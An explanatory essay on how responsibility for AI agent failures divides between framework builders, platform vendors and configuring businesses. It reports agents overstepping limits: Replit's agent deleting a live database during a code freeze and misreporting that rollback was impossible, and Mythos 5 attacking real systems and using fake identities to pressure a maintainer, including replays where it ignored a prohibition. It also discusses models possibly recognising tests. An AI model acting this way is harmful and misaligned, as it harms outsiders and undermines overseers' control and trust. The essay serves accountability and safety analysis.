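# Dividing responsibility between the builders of AI agent frameworks and the businesses that configure them

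## Who sets what in a business's AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. It can send an email, change a database record or delete a file, where a chatbot would answer a question and leave a person to act on the answer. Businesses use agents to write software, deal with customers and run office routines. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 agent products, cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. According to the European Commission's guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, "AI agent" has no legal definition, although most agents count as AI systems under EU law.

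Businesses usually build an agent by renting a language model from one company, getting the software that runs it from another, and supplying a goal and access to their own systems. If the agent destroys something valuable, the firm that wrote the software and the business that configured it can each point to a choice the other made. Any division of duties and losses between them has to start with who made which choice.

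### How an agent runs

A language model on its own only produces text. The agent framework, which engineers also call a scaffold or a harness, is a separate program that turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. Some writers reserve "scaffold" for what exists before a run starts and "harness" for what executes the run, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the software keeps rebuilding the scaffold during the run, so the distinction does not work well in practice.

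On each pass through the loop, the framework sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the history of the run. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command to delete a folder. The framework checks that request against its limits. If the request passes, the tool carries it out, and the framework adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

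Anthropic, which trains the Claude models and publishes a framework for them, documents a short run of this kind. A programmer asks the agent to fix some failing tests. In the first turn the model calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. In the second it reads two files. In the third it edits one of the files and reruns the tests, which pass. The fourth turn contains only text reporting the fix, so the loop ends. A cap of two turns would have stopped this run before the edit. Without a cap, the loop continues until the model stops calling tools.

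The model picks the action, but the action happens only if the framework allows it. Anthropic tells developers that Claude determines which tools to call, "but you control whether those calls are allowed to execute". A refusal does not normally end the run. The framework reports the rejection to the model, which typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed, so a business that has blocked one way of deleting files has not necessarily blocked the others.

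An AI agent's framework helps determine how the agent behaves. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) lists what the framework decides, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the agent keeps its working notes, how it recovers from failures and when a run may stop. In the paper's tests with the small model GPT-5.4-mini, a purpose-built framework completed 36% of the tasks in a benchmark of command-line work. When the researchers wrote out that framework's policy as plain instructions and gave them to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the figure rose to 57.3%. These scores measure task completion and not safety directly, but they show that the model alone does not determine how an agent performs.

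### The parties

IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, sets out the chain of firms behind an agent in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In slightly plainer terms, the chain is as follows.

- The model developer trains the language model. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued depend on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini.
- The framework builder writes the loop, the limits and often a set of basic tools. This may be a company or an open-source project.
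- The tool maker writes a tool integration, the code that lets an agent act on an outside system such as a mailbox or a payment service.
- The platform vendor sells a ready-made product, usually hosted on the vendor's own servers, in which a business can set up agents without assembling a framework. Thirteen of the 30 catalogued products are of this type, Microsoft Copilot Studio among them.
- The configuring business sets the agent's mission, permissions and limits and puts it to work.
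- The end user gives the agent requests or works with what it produces.

The chain has no place for people who never touch the agent and still suffer from what it does.

These are roles, and one firm can hold several of them. Anthropic, for example, is both a model developer and a framework builder. A business that buys only direct access to Anthropic's models has to write the tool loop itself, so it is its own framework builder, but a company that buys a finished agent on a hosted platform may write little more than the mission. The labels also vary between sources. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "deployer" for the firm that adapts a trained model for a particular use. The EU AI Act uses it for whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, and the adapting firm may well be a "provider" under the Act.

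Knowledge, like control, is unevenly divided. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, observe that model developers have most of the technical expertise but cannot fully foresee risks that arise only when their model is combined with particular tools in a particular workplace. Firms further down the chain know the workplace but depend on the developer for information about the model. They are often told little. Staufer and colleagues looked for 240 items of safety information across the 30 products they studied and found nothing public for 135 of those items.

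### The settings

The table below describes the common case, in which a business runs a framework on its own machines. On a hosted platform, the vendor takes on the framework builder's role and may also hold the logs and control some of the settings.

| Setting | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who sees its effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions) | The framework builder supplies a base text; the business adds to it or replaces it | The business at any time; the builder with a new release | The business, in how the agent behaves |
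| Mission | The business, or an end user who types a request | The business | The business, and anyone whose data or money the mission touches |
| Tool list | The builder and tool makers supply tools; the business selects from them | The business; a tool maker can also alter what its own server offers | The business and the owner of the outside system |
| Credentials (keys and passwords) | The business | The business, or the owner of the system they open | The business and the owner of that system |
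| Step cap | The builder sets a default or leaves it blank; the business can enter its own | The business | The business, when a run stops early or goes on too long |
| Spending cap | The builder provides the mechanism; the business enters the amount | The business | The business, on its bill for model use |
| Approval step | The builder writes the mechanism and its default; the business decides which actions must wait, and for whom | The business | The employee who approves, and anyone the action harms |
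| Logging | The builder decides what the software can record; the business decides what to keep | Both | Whoever investigates afterwards |

The business appears in every row of the third column, so it formally controls everything. But the right to change a setting is of little use to a business that does not know the setting exists or what it covers, and several of these settings cover less than one would expect from their names.

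Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* how Codex assembles a prompt. The framework takes its basic instructions from the user's configuration file if that file specifies any, and otherwise uses text that OpenAI ships with the software. OpenAI's bundled templates supply the wording on permissions. The server that hosts the model adds its own system message and sets the order of the opening items. The model receives the result as one document, though different people wrote its parts and perhaps none of them has read the whole.

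Tools have a similar gap. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer that limits what a command can reach. Bolin notes that tools the user connects from outside run without that protection and have to enforce their own guardrails. The servers behind these tools can also change the list of tools they offer during a run. A business that reads "sandboxed" on the framework's front page may not realise that the sandbox covers only the framework's own tools.

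The spending cap in Anthropic's framework applies only to the cost of calling the model. It doesn't limit the money an agent moves through a payment tool or the value of what it deletes. Even the model bill can exceed the cap, because the framework checks spending only after each response arrives.

Telling an agent not to do something is different from making it unable to do it. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. Credentials and tool lists determine the action-space, while instructions and human involvement shape the autonomy. IMDA advises businesses to prefer hard limits to written instructions wherever they can, and to give an agent only the access its task requires. One reason is that when a run grows long, Anthropic's framework replaces the older part of the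 conversation with a summary, which may omit early instructions. For example, the summary may drop a sentence in the opening request that forbids deleting customer files, but the agent can't use a credential that the business never issued, however long the run.

The builder of a free framework barely appears in the last column. Once a business downloads the software and runs it on its own machines, the builder cannot see the mission, the credentials or the damage unless somebody reports back.

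### The photo-storage company

An invented case shows how these choices combine. A company that stores photographs for the public builds an agent on a free, open-source framework and connects it to another firm's language model. By default, the framework lets its deletion tools run without approval and caps every run at 25 steps. The company raises the cap to 500, lets the agent delete stored files, and gives it the mission "cut storage costs by 20%". It leaves the approval setting unchanged, and the agent deletes the photos of 4,000 customers.

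Nothing in the loop malfunctioned. Deleting photographs does reduce storage costs, and the mission included a target but didn't list anything the agent had to leave alone. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, regard such gaps as normal in any delegation, since anticipating every scenario would cost far too much. A human employee given the same one-line brief would probably have guessed that customers' photos were off limits. The company relied on the agent to make the same guess, and neither wrote the restriction down nor withheld permission to delete the photos.

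It is hard to tell whether the original cap of 25 steps would have limited the damage. The cap counts passes through the loop, not files, and a single pass can run a command that empties an entire folder. The agent might have destroyed everything within 25 steps, or the run might have ended while it was still examining what was there.

Later, the company also uses the agent to rank job applicants. The framework stays the same, and its builder doesn't know about the new use.

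### Four senses of responsibility

The question of who is responsible for the lost photos contains several separate questions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts them using a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, starting with causation. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The deletion right was a cause, because the agent could not have deleted anything without it. The missing approval step was also a cause, provided that a person asked to approve the deletions would have refused. A choice by the company and a choice by the framework builder are therefore both among the causes, and the test does not rank them. Porter and colleagues hold that legal liability and moral blame both require causation, but that causation alone establishes neither. What else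 is required depends on which of four kinds of responsibility is in question.

A firm's duties to a regulator depend on its role. The law may require a firm in a given role to test a system, document it or keep a person in charge of it, and the firm can breach such a duty even if nobody is harmed. The regulator can then order changes or impose a fine, but neither compensates a customer. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act does not let individuals sue under it, although they can bring claims under other EU laws.

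Liability to an injured person, by contrast, arises only once there is an injury. In common-law countries, the claim is usually for negligence, which requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty was meant to prevent. Strict liability for defective products depends on the state of the product, regardless of whether anyone was careless. The 4,000 customers would be asking about this kind of responsibility and would care little about the contract terms between the company and its suppliers.

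That fine print is the third kind. A contract can settle which of two firms finally bears a loss, and vendors tend to draft it in their own favour. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) cites a study by Treude of fourteen policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, in which the vendors gave customers the rights to the output and left them responsible for its correctness, legality and consequences. But with very limited exceptions, contractual duties run only between the parties to the contract, and the photo company's customers never accepted the framework licence that the company agreed to.

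For moral blame, Porter and colleagues ask whether the person or institution could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of the care owed to others. The engineer who typed "500" is the easiest person to find, so the search for who is to blame may stop there. Porter and colleagues discuss this pattern under the name "moral crumple zone", in which the human nearest to an accident takes the blame for a failure that began elsewhere. Managers also approved the mission, and someone at the framework project decided, for every business that would download the software, that deletion should need no approval. The agent itself cannot be blamed or held liable, because it is not a legal person or, on the prevailing view among philosophers, a moral agent.

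## How much do a framework's defaults decide?

The photo-storage company raised the step cap but left the approval setting alone, so the framework builder's choice on approval stood. The same would happen at any business that downloaded the software and never opened that part of the configuration. A default threshold may take the builder one line of code and end up in thousands of installations. How much defaults decide depends on which ones frameworks ship with and how many businesses later change them.

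### Step caps

LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain, stops a run after 25 steps unless the business sets another number, according to LangChain's reference page *recursion_limit*. A single step can include several tool calls. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer posting as nirgi had set a cap of 50 and was puzzled when a run of 17 model calls and 60 tool calls finished without reaching it. Another user found from the source code of the JavaScript version that the cap counts ticks of the framework's scheduler. Each model call is one tick, and so is each round of tool calls, however many tools run in parallel.

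A basic agent therefore uses about two steps for each model call, so the default limit of 25 steps allows roughly a dozen rounds of tool use. Separate caps on model calls and tool calls exist, but the business has to add them.

Other defaults from the same company are much looser. Deep Agents, LangChain's package for long-running work, allows 10,000 steps in its JavaScript version, according to the forum post *How much can I customize LLM calls in createDeepAgent()?*. Defaults can also change between releases. LangChain altered the step cap for its standard agent in March 2026, and the release notes, *github langchain-ai/langchain langchain==1.2.14*, mention this in one line, without giving a figure. A business can't always lower the cap. One LangChain component, documented in *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, rejects any value below 25 and falls back to another setting, because a lower cap "would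 break otherwise-valid runs".

CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two other widely used frameworks, also have step caps. But a cap limits only the code that runs through it. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, wrote a program that searches an agent's source code for loops that could call a model or tool indefinitely. Across 6,549 agent projects, it flagged 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

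That is under 1% of the projects, but it is better read as a minimum because the program finds only loops visible in the code, and the 68 confirmed cases don't show how many it missed. In one confirmed case, the developers put a loop inside the code that calls the model, and it ran as long as the model's output included another web search request. A cap that counts model calls from outside that code would count the entire loop as one call.

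### Approval and isolation

General-purpose frameworks leave most of the checking to whoever builds on them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) scores LangGraph 1.2.10, CrewAI 1.15.13 and Microsoft's AutoGen against eight requirements for identity and authorisation, based on a live test of LangGraph and a reading of the other two's code. None meets any of the eight by default. In what the paper takes as common practice, the main agent holds one broad credential and passes it unchanged to every tool and helper agent, and the model's reasoning determines whether an action is allowed. LangGraph had reached version 1.2.23 by 19 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so a business has to check findings like these against the release it runs.

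LangChain supplies an approval step that pauses the agent while a person approves, edits or rejects a tool call. Developers have to add this step, and an agent built from the basic example in the company's announcement runs without it.

Coding agents usually ship with tighter settings, probably in part because their makers know roughly what people will use them for. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts products by what they permit before the user configures anything. It classes Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI as closed by default. It classes Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and the code editor Cursor as partly open, meaning they allowed common actions but asked before taking dangerous ones.

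The same paper describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent, as denying actions at one layer and allowing tools inside its sandbox. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) tested OpenClaw with approval required before every command and found that the approval setting exists only for the command tool. The tools that read and write files have no approval step, and the option that would confine them to the working folder is off by default. The agent went ahead without asking in 19 test cases, 13 involving disclosure of data and six involving writing. Another agent, Hermes, had a rule denying everything, but its file-search tool launched commands that the rule did not cover. In both products, a business can choose the strict setting, but the builder's code determines which actions it covers.

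Anthropic and Cursor have since moved from asking the user to an automated check, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* explain. The table covers six frameworks and products.

| Framework | Approval by default | What tools can reach by default | How a business changes it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
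| LangGraph 1.2.10 (September 2026) | None | Whatever the agent's credential opens | Adds an approval step in code | *Delegation Without Trust*; LangChain |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 (September 2026) | No built-in authorisation | Whatever the agent's credential opens | Writes its own check | *Delegation Without Trust* |
| Codex (May 2026) | Closed until configured | The working folder, inside an operating-system sandbox | Selects a looser mode, up to "Full Access" | *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* |
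| Claude Code (since August 2026) | Automated check on most plans | The user's machine; the sandbox is optional | Administrator fixes the mode for the whole organisation | Anthropic |
| Cursor (2026) | Automated check for new users | The user's machine, with sandboxing for some commands | Changes the agent settings | Gomes and McPeak |
| OpenClaw (September 2026) | None for file tools | Files outside the working folder as well | Switches on the folder restriction | *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* |

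Record-keeping also depends on add-ons. When a LangGraph run hits its step cap, the framework raises an error and does not return the work done so far. The business can recover that work only if it was streaming the run or had attached a component that saves each step. After an accident, those saved steps may be the best evidence of what the agent did.

### What product makers disclose

A developer can read the code of an open-source framework, but a business that buys a finished product relies on what the vendor publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* measures how much vendors publish. It covers products that work with little configuration and leaves out development frameworks such as LangGraph. Staufer and colleagues used public documents to fill in 45 fields, including eight about safety, for each of 30 products. They did not test any of the products. They gave the companies four weeks to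 correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Public safety information is scarcest for the products that businesses configure themselves. Enterprise platforms had none in 69 of 104 safety fields (66%), compared with 24 of 40 (60%) for agents that operate a web browser and 42 of 96 (44%) for chat products. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 products, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four products had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in one.

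When a field is empty, a business comparing platforms can't see test results before it buys. The vendor may still have done testing, and some vendors may share results privately with customers.

In the index, Staufer and colleagues also found sandboxing documented for nine of the 30 products and no guardrails documented for another nine. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms document ways for customers to set up guardrails but no sandbox or other containment. Ten of the 30 products provide a detailed trace of the agent's actions, while 12 offer either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the customer reaches a usage limit. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically, such as when a database record changes, can run in the background without it.

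### Who changes the defaults

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user before it ran a command or modified a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. Many users loosened that setting. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% had rules allowing any command, and another 43% had exempted interpreters such as Python, which has much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks turned off.

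The same figures show that some users kept the default even though it interrupted them constantly. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 38% had done neither. An earlier Anthropic study, reposted as The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that the longer users had held an account, the more often they let the agent run without manual approval. Anthropic noted that part of the trend may reflect people gradually adjusting a product that starts out asking about everything.

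These figures cover one coding tool and count users, not businesses. They also concern a default that people notice, and people notice step caps too. A developer posting as UK59 in *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?* had learned of LangGraph's limit from the error message that ended a run, and another user replied with code that doubled it to 50. A permissive default produces no error message. OpenClaw users get no warning that the file tools can reach outside the working folder, and the photo company got no warning that its deletion tools ran without approval.

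If that pattern holds generally, users mostly change defaults to loosen them, so a lax default will last longer than a strict one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* adds that users of closed systems often relax a setting and later forget doing so. An organisation may therefore be running on looser settings than anyone there remembers choosing.

Vendors can also change a default for existing customers who have never chosen a setting. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic switched new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans from manual approval to "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Users who had chosen their own setting kept it. In businesses on the Team plan that had never changed the setting, Anthropic's software replaced employees in approving commands. Auto mode stayed optional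 at first for large organisations, and Anthropic promised to notify their administrators before making it the default. Cursor made its own automated check the default for new users only.

### What happens when people are asked

Anthropic justified the change with data on how people respond to permission prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of them. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and even an attentive reviewer would approve most of them. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

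The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so an engineer guarding a live database may block more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. The decline over a session is more informative. Testers blocked about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the complaint that people stop reading them.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the sessions, they came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and people may choose manual approval for their riskier work. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favour fewer interruptions, since its business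 customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes.

People review some kinds of requests more carefully than others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Many of those rejections presumably concern taste or approach rather than danger, but they show that people do read requests that come rarely and cover something they care about.

### Can a builder set limits for a use it cannot see?

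Framework builders can fairly object that they do not know how businesses will use their software. The same agent loop may tidy test files at one company and manage a photo archive at another, and no single step limit suits both. LangChain's default limits range from 25 to 10,000. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, which explains the error users see at the limit, says that complex agents may reach the default in normal operation, and its sample code raises the limit to 1,000.

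Builders can add that people turn off strict settings. Gusto, a company quoted in Anthropic's announcement, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Before Cursor introduced its automated check, some of its enterprise customers saw roughly 40% of agent actions blocked, and an organisation with that many blocked will look for ways to avoid the restrictions. Gomes and McPeak report that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once with the check in place, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because one counts actions and the other counts chats.

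The approval data support the second objection, at least for step-by-step prompts. A builder that makes "ask before everything" the default gives the business little protection and creates a record that an employee approved the command that caused the harm. That employee is the moral crumple zone that Porter and colleagues describe.

The builder may still have reason to decide some things itself. The right number of steps depends on how the agent is used, but whether an action can be undone depends much less on that. Anthropic's automated check divides responsibility along these lines. Anthropic gives the reviewing model the same fixed instructions for every customer on how to work out what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. The business can then specify which systems it trusts, what else to block and what to exempt. The product comes with more than twenty blocking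 rules, including one against mass deletion of cloud storage.

Under the fixed text, a vague request also does not authorize a drastic step. For example, "clean up my branches" does not permit deleting a batch of them. By the same reasoning, "cut storage costs by 20%" would not permit deleting customers' photographs. A check like this could have stopped the photo company's agent even though its builder knew nothing about the business.

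Such a check can fail. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, later tested a strengthened version on synthetic cases designed to defeat it, and the check missed 7% of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The check also needs extra model calls. A volunteer project could write the rules, but the business that ran them would pay for those calls. Leaving the folder restriction on, or having deletion tools ask by default, would cost the project almost nothing.

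The experiment also makes it harder to say what caused the loss of the photos. The missing approval step was a cause only if a person asked to approve the deletions would have refused, and about six in seven of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. If the company's employee had been clicking through a long series of prompts, they would probably have approved the deletions too. They would have been more likely to refuse if the run's only request had been to delete the files of 4,000 customers. The builder decides whether the employee sees many prompts or one, so even a recorded approval depends partly on the builder's design.

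## In real failures, whose setting was it?

In July 2025 a coding agent lost a real customer's data, much as the invented agent lost the photo company's, though this time the data was recovered. In that accident and three later ones, the setting behind the harm often belonged to someone other than the person instructing the agent.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a hosted platform on which people build software by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had worked with the agent for nine days when it deleted his app's live database, which held executives' contact details. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was supposed to change. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it.

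The deletion was possible because the agent could access live data while doing development work. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company article reporting that Lemkin's app, its database and the agent all ran on Replit. Replit therefore decided what the agent could access. Lemkin's freeze and his demand to see changes before they were made were only instructions in a conversation. In IMDA's terms, he had limited the agent's autonomy but left its action-space as Replit had set it.

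In a post on X reproduced by The Stack, Lemkin asked how anyone could use the tool in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", said it "should never be possible", and did not blame the customer. He offered a refund and promised a postmortem, NDTV reported. Within days Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones. Fortune (2025) lists two more changes: a better rollback function and a "planning-only" mode that lets users work with the agent without putting live code at risk. Lemkin had tried to get something close to that mode by asking the agent for it.

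The lasting loss was small. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data by hand after the agent told him a rollback would not work, while Fast Company says Replit recovered it. Either way, the agent was wrong about the rollback, which is a reason to distrust its other statements about the accident. In screenshots Lemkin posted, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". A language model will produce a plausible explanation on request, whether or not it matches what happened in the run.

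Lemkin bears some responsibility. He let an agent work for days with access to data he cared about, and Fast Company concluded that people who build software this way may overestimate what the agents can do. But Replit could build a safeguard for every customer at once that would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent did, and it did so over a weekend or two.

### A connection nobody chose

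On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability, and it later added a fourth. One outside partner had built all four tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet.

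Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude's target was a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. Claude could not reach the fictional company, found the real site and compromised it. In another incident, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, treating the upload as part of the simulation.

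Nobody chose the decisive setting in this case. The partner made the error, but it mattered more because the instructions contained a false statement about the network, which gave the model a reason to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic had also run the models without the cyber safeguards in its released products, as is standard in such tests, and said that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The owners of the affected systems had no part in any of these choices, and Anthropic notified them after the intrusion.

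Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents but missed a batch that also had internet access. In August, while preparing material for an outside reviewer, it found that batch, which included a break-in from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first scan selected, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic had overlooked the break-in for about seven months despite having all the logs and the staff to search them, and most businesses that configure an agent keep far fewer records.

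### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had a comparable incident that same July, but it had opened the internet connection on purpose. Its agents had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

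In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the task by permitted means and turned to an open-source project unrelated to the test. It submitted a malicious change to the project's code and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious, and the maintainer refused the change. AISI found that no harm resulted, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

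AISI made nearly all the choices that made the failure possible. It gave agents internet access so they could download tools, but did not instruct them to avoid using that access on outsiders or deceiving people. It had no dedicated real-time monitoring of its tests, so the alarm came from general network security. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It could do this only because the model developers let trusted testers disable them, so this setting was a joint choice.

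In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt made things worse by putting the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with the faulty prompt, the model tried to attack the forbidden route anyway. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI also saw agents target outsiders in runs with correct instructions.

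Each organisation accepted part of the blame. AISI wrote that "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour", though only "to some degree". Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic also noted that the faulty instructions had made legitimate success "very difficult, if not impossible", and that the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Neither organisation was being sued, which probably made it easier to be candid than it would be after a real loss.

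Volunteers spent time fending off the agent, the code-hosting site GitHub helped clean up, and AISI stopped its own riskiest tests for about two months. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and revised how it designs tests.

AISI's explanation for the open connection applies well beyond testing. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". An unchanged setting can become dangerous when the model changes. The same can happen to a framework's default limits when a business connects last year's framework to this year's model.

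### A place in a fitness class

In a much smaller case, a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The person who lost the place had no dealings with the agent, its maker or its user.

The request looks innocent, like "cut storage costs by 20%". Whether the user or the builder was better placed to prevent the outcome depends on which tools came with the agent, which ones the user added, and whether the agent had to get confirmation before changing someone else's booking. Axios identifies neither the agent nor its maker and includes no response from either, so nobody can divide the responsibility from its account. The operator of the booking system may also share responsibility if the system let an outsider cancel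 other people's places.

Lemkin bought everything from one vendor, which could change the design for him, and AISI ran its tests in its own environment. A business like the photo company, which downloads a stranger's framework and connects it to a third company's model, has more parties to question and gets less information from each, so it has a greater need for a technical way to trace the cause.

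### Finding the step that went wrong

An investigator can start with the log and look for the action that caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this. Their Who&When dataset contains failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together, for example with one planning and another browsing the web. Human annotators marked which agent was responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. The paper defines that error as the earliest action that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

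The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Showing a model the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, and going through the log step by step worked better for finding the step. Models have improved greatly since, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

A perfect score on Who&When would still leave the legal question open, because the answer to each problem is one agent and one of its actions. In the photo company's log, the decisive error would be the command that deleted the photographs. The company had granted deletion rights before the run began, and the builder had decided not to require approval even earlier, before the company downloaded the software. A log records what the agent did, so it doesn't show that an approval step was missing. Investigators have to examine the settings alongside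 the log to consider them as causes.

### Replaying a run with one thing changed

Investigators can test a suspected cause directly by replaying the run. They restore a saved run to a chosen point, change one element and let the agent continue. Because a language model can respond differently each time, a single replay proves little, so they have to repeat both the original and the altered version many times and compare how often the harm occurs. They must also simulate or seal off the agent's tools, or the replay might repeat the damage.

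AISI and Anthropic both did this with the worst run from July and published their results on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's experiment. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious change, AISI edited the summary that replaces the older part of a long run, adding facts that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another program made up the outside world's responses. Anthropic instead edited the transcript, including the model's own earlier reasoning. The table combines both sets of results, as Bot Mutiny summarises them.

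| Who ran it | Where the replay started | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early in the run | Nothing | Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Anthropic | Early in the run | A note in the model's reasoning that its actions might harm real people | It began the attack in 13% |
| Anthropic | Before the attack | Newer models in place of Mythos 5 | They began the attack in 0% to 13% |
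| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | Nothing | Mythos 5 stopped of its own accord in 2% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | Evidence that the developers were real | It stopped in 5% |
| AISI | Just before the malicious change | 16 edits pointing to a real, unrelated maintainer | It continued in every replay |
| AISI | Just before the malicious change | The same edits plus a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | It continued in 3 of 25 |

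The same information made a large difference early in the run and almost none later. Anthropic suggests a kind of "momentum" as the explanation. Timing may not be the only factor, because a note inside the model's own reasoning could influence it more than a fact in a summary. If timing matters this much, an approval step that pauses an agent before it commits to a plan is more useful than one that interrupts it halfway through. This fits the earlier evidence that people also review whole plans more carefully than single commands.

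Järviniemi and colleagues treat the last row as a warning, since an agent that attacks in 12% of replays despite an explicit prohibition is not safe to leave alone. The row also bears on AISI's share of the responsibility. AISI's original instructions contained no such prohibition, and adding one cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%. AISI explained in August that it had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed one. The replays indicate that including it would have helped a good deal, at least alongside the other 16 edits.

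Running a different model in the same setup helps test how much responsibility belongs to the model's developer. Newer Anthropic models mostly did not start the attack, so something about Mythos 5 was a cause as well. AISI found the same pattern in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, where Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected far more often that someone was testing their conduct, so AISI cannot say whether their behavior has improved or they have only become better at spotting tests.

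### Why the shares do not add up

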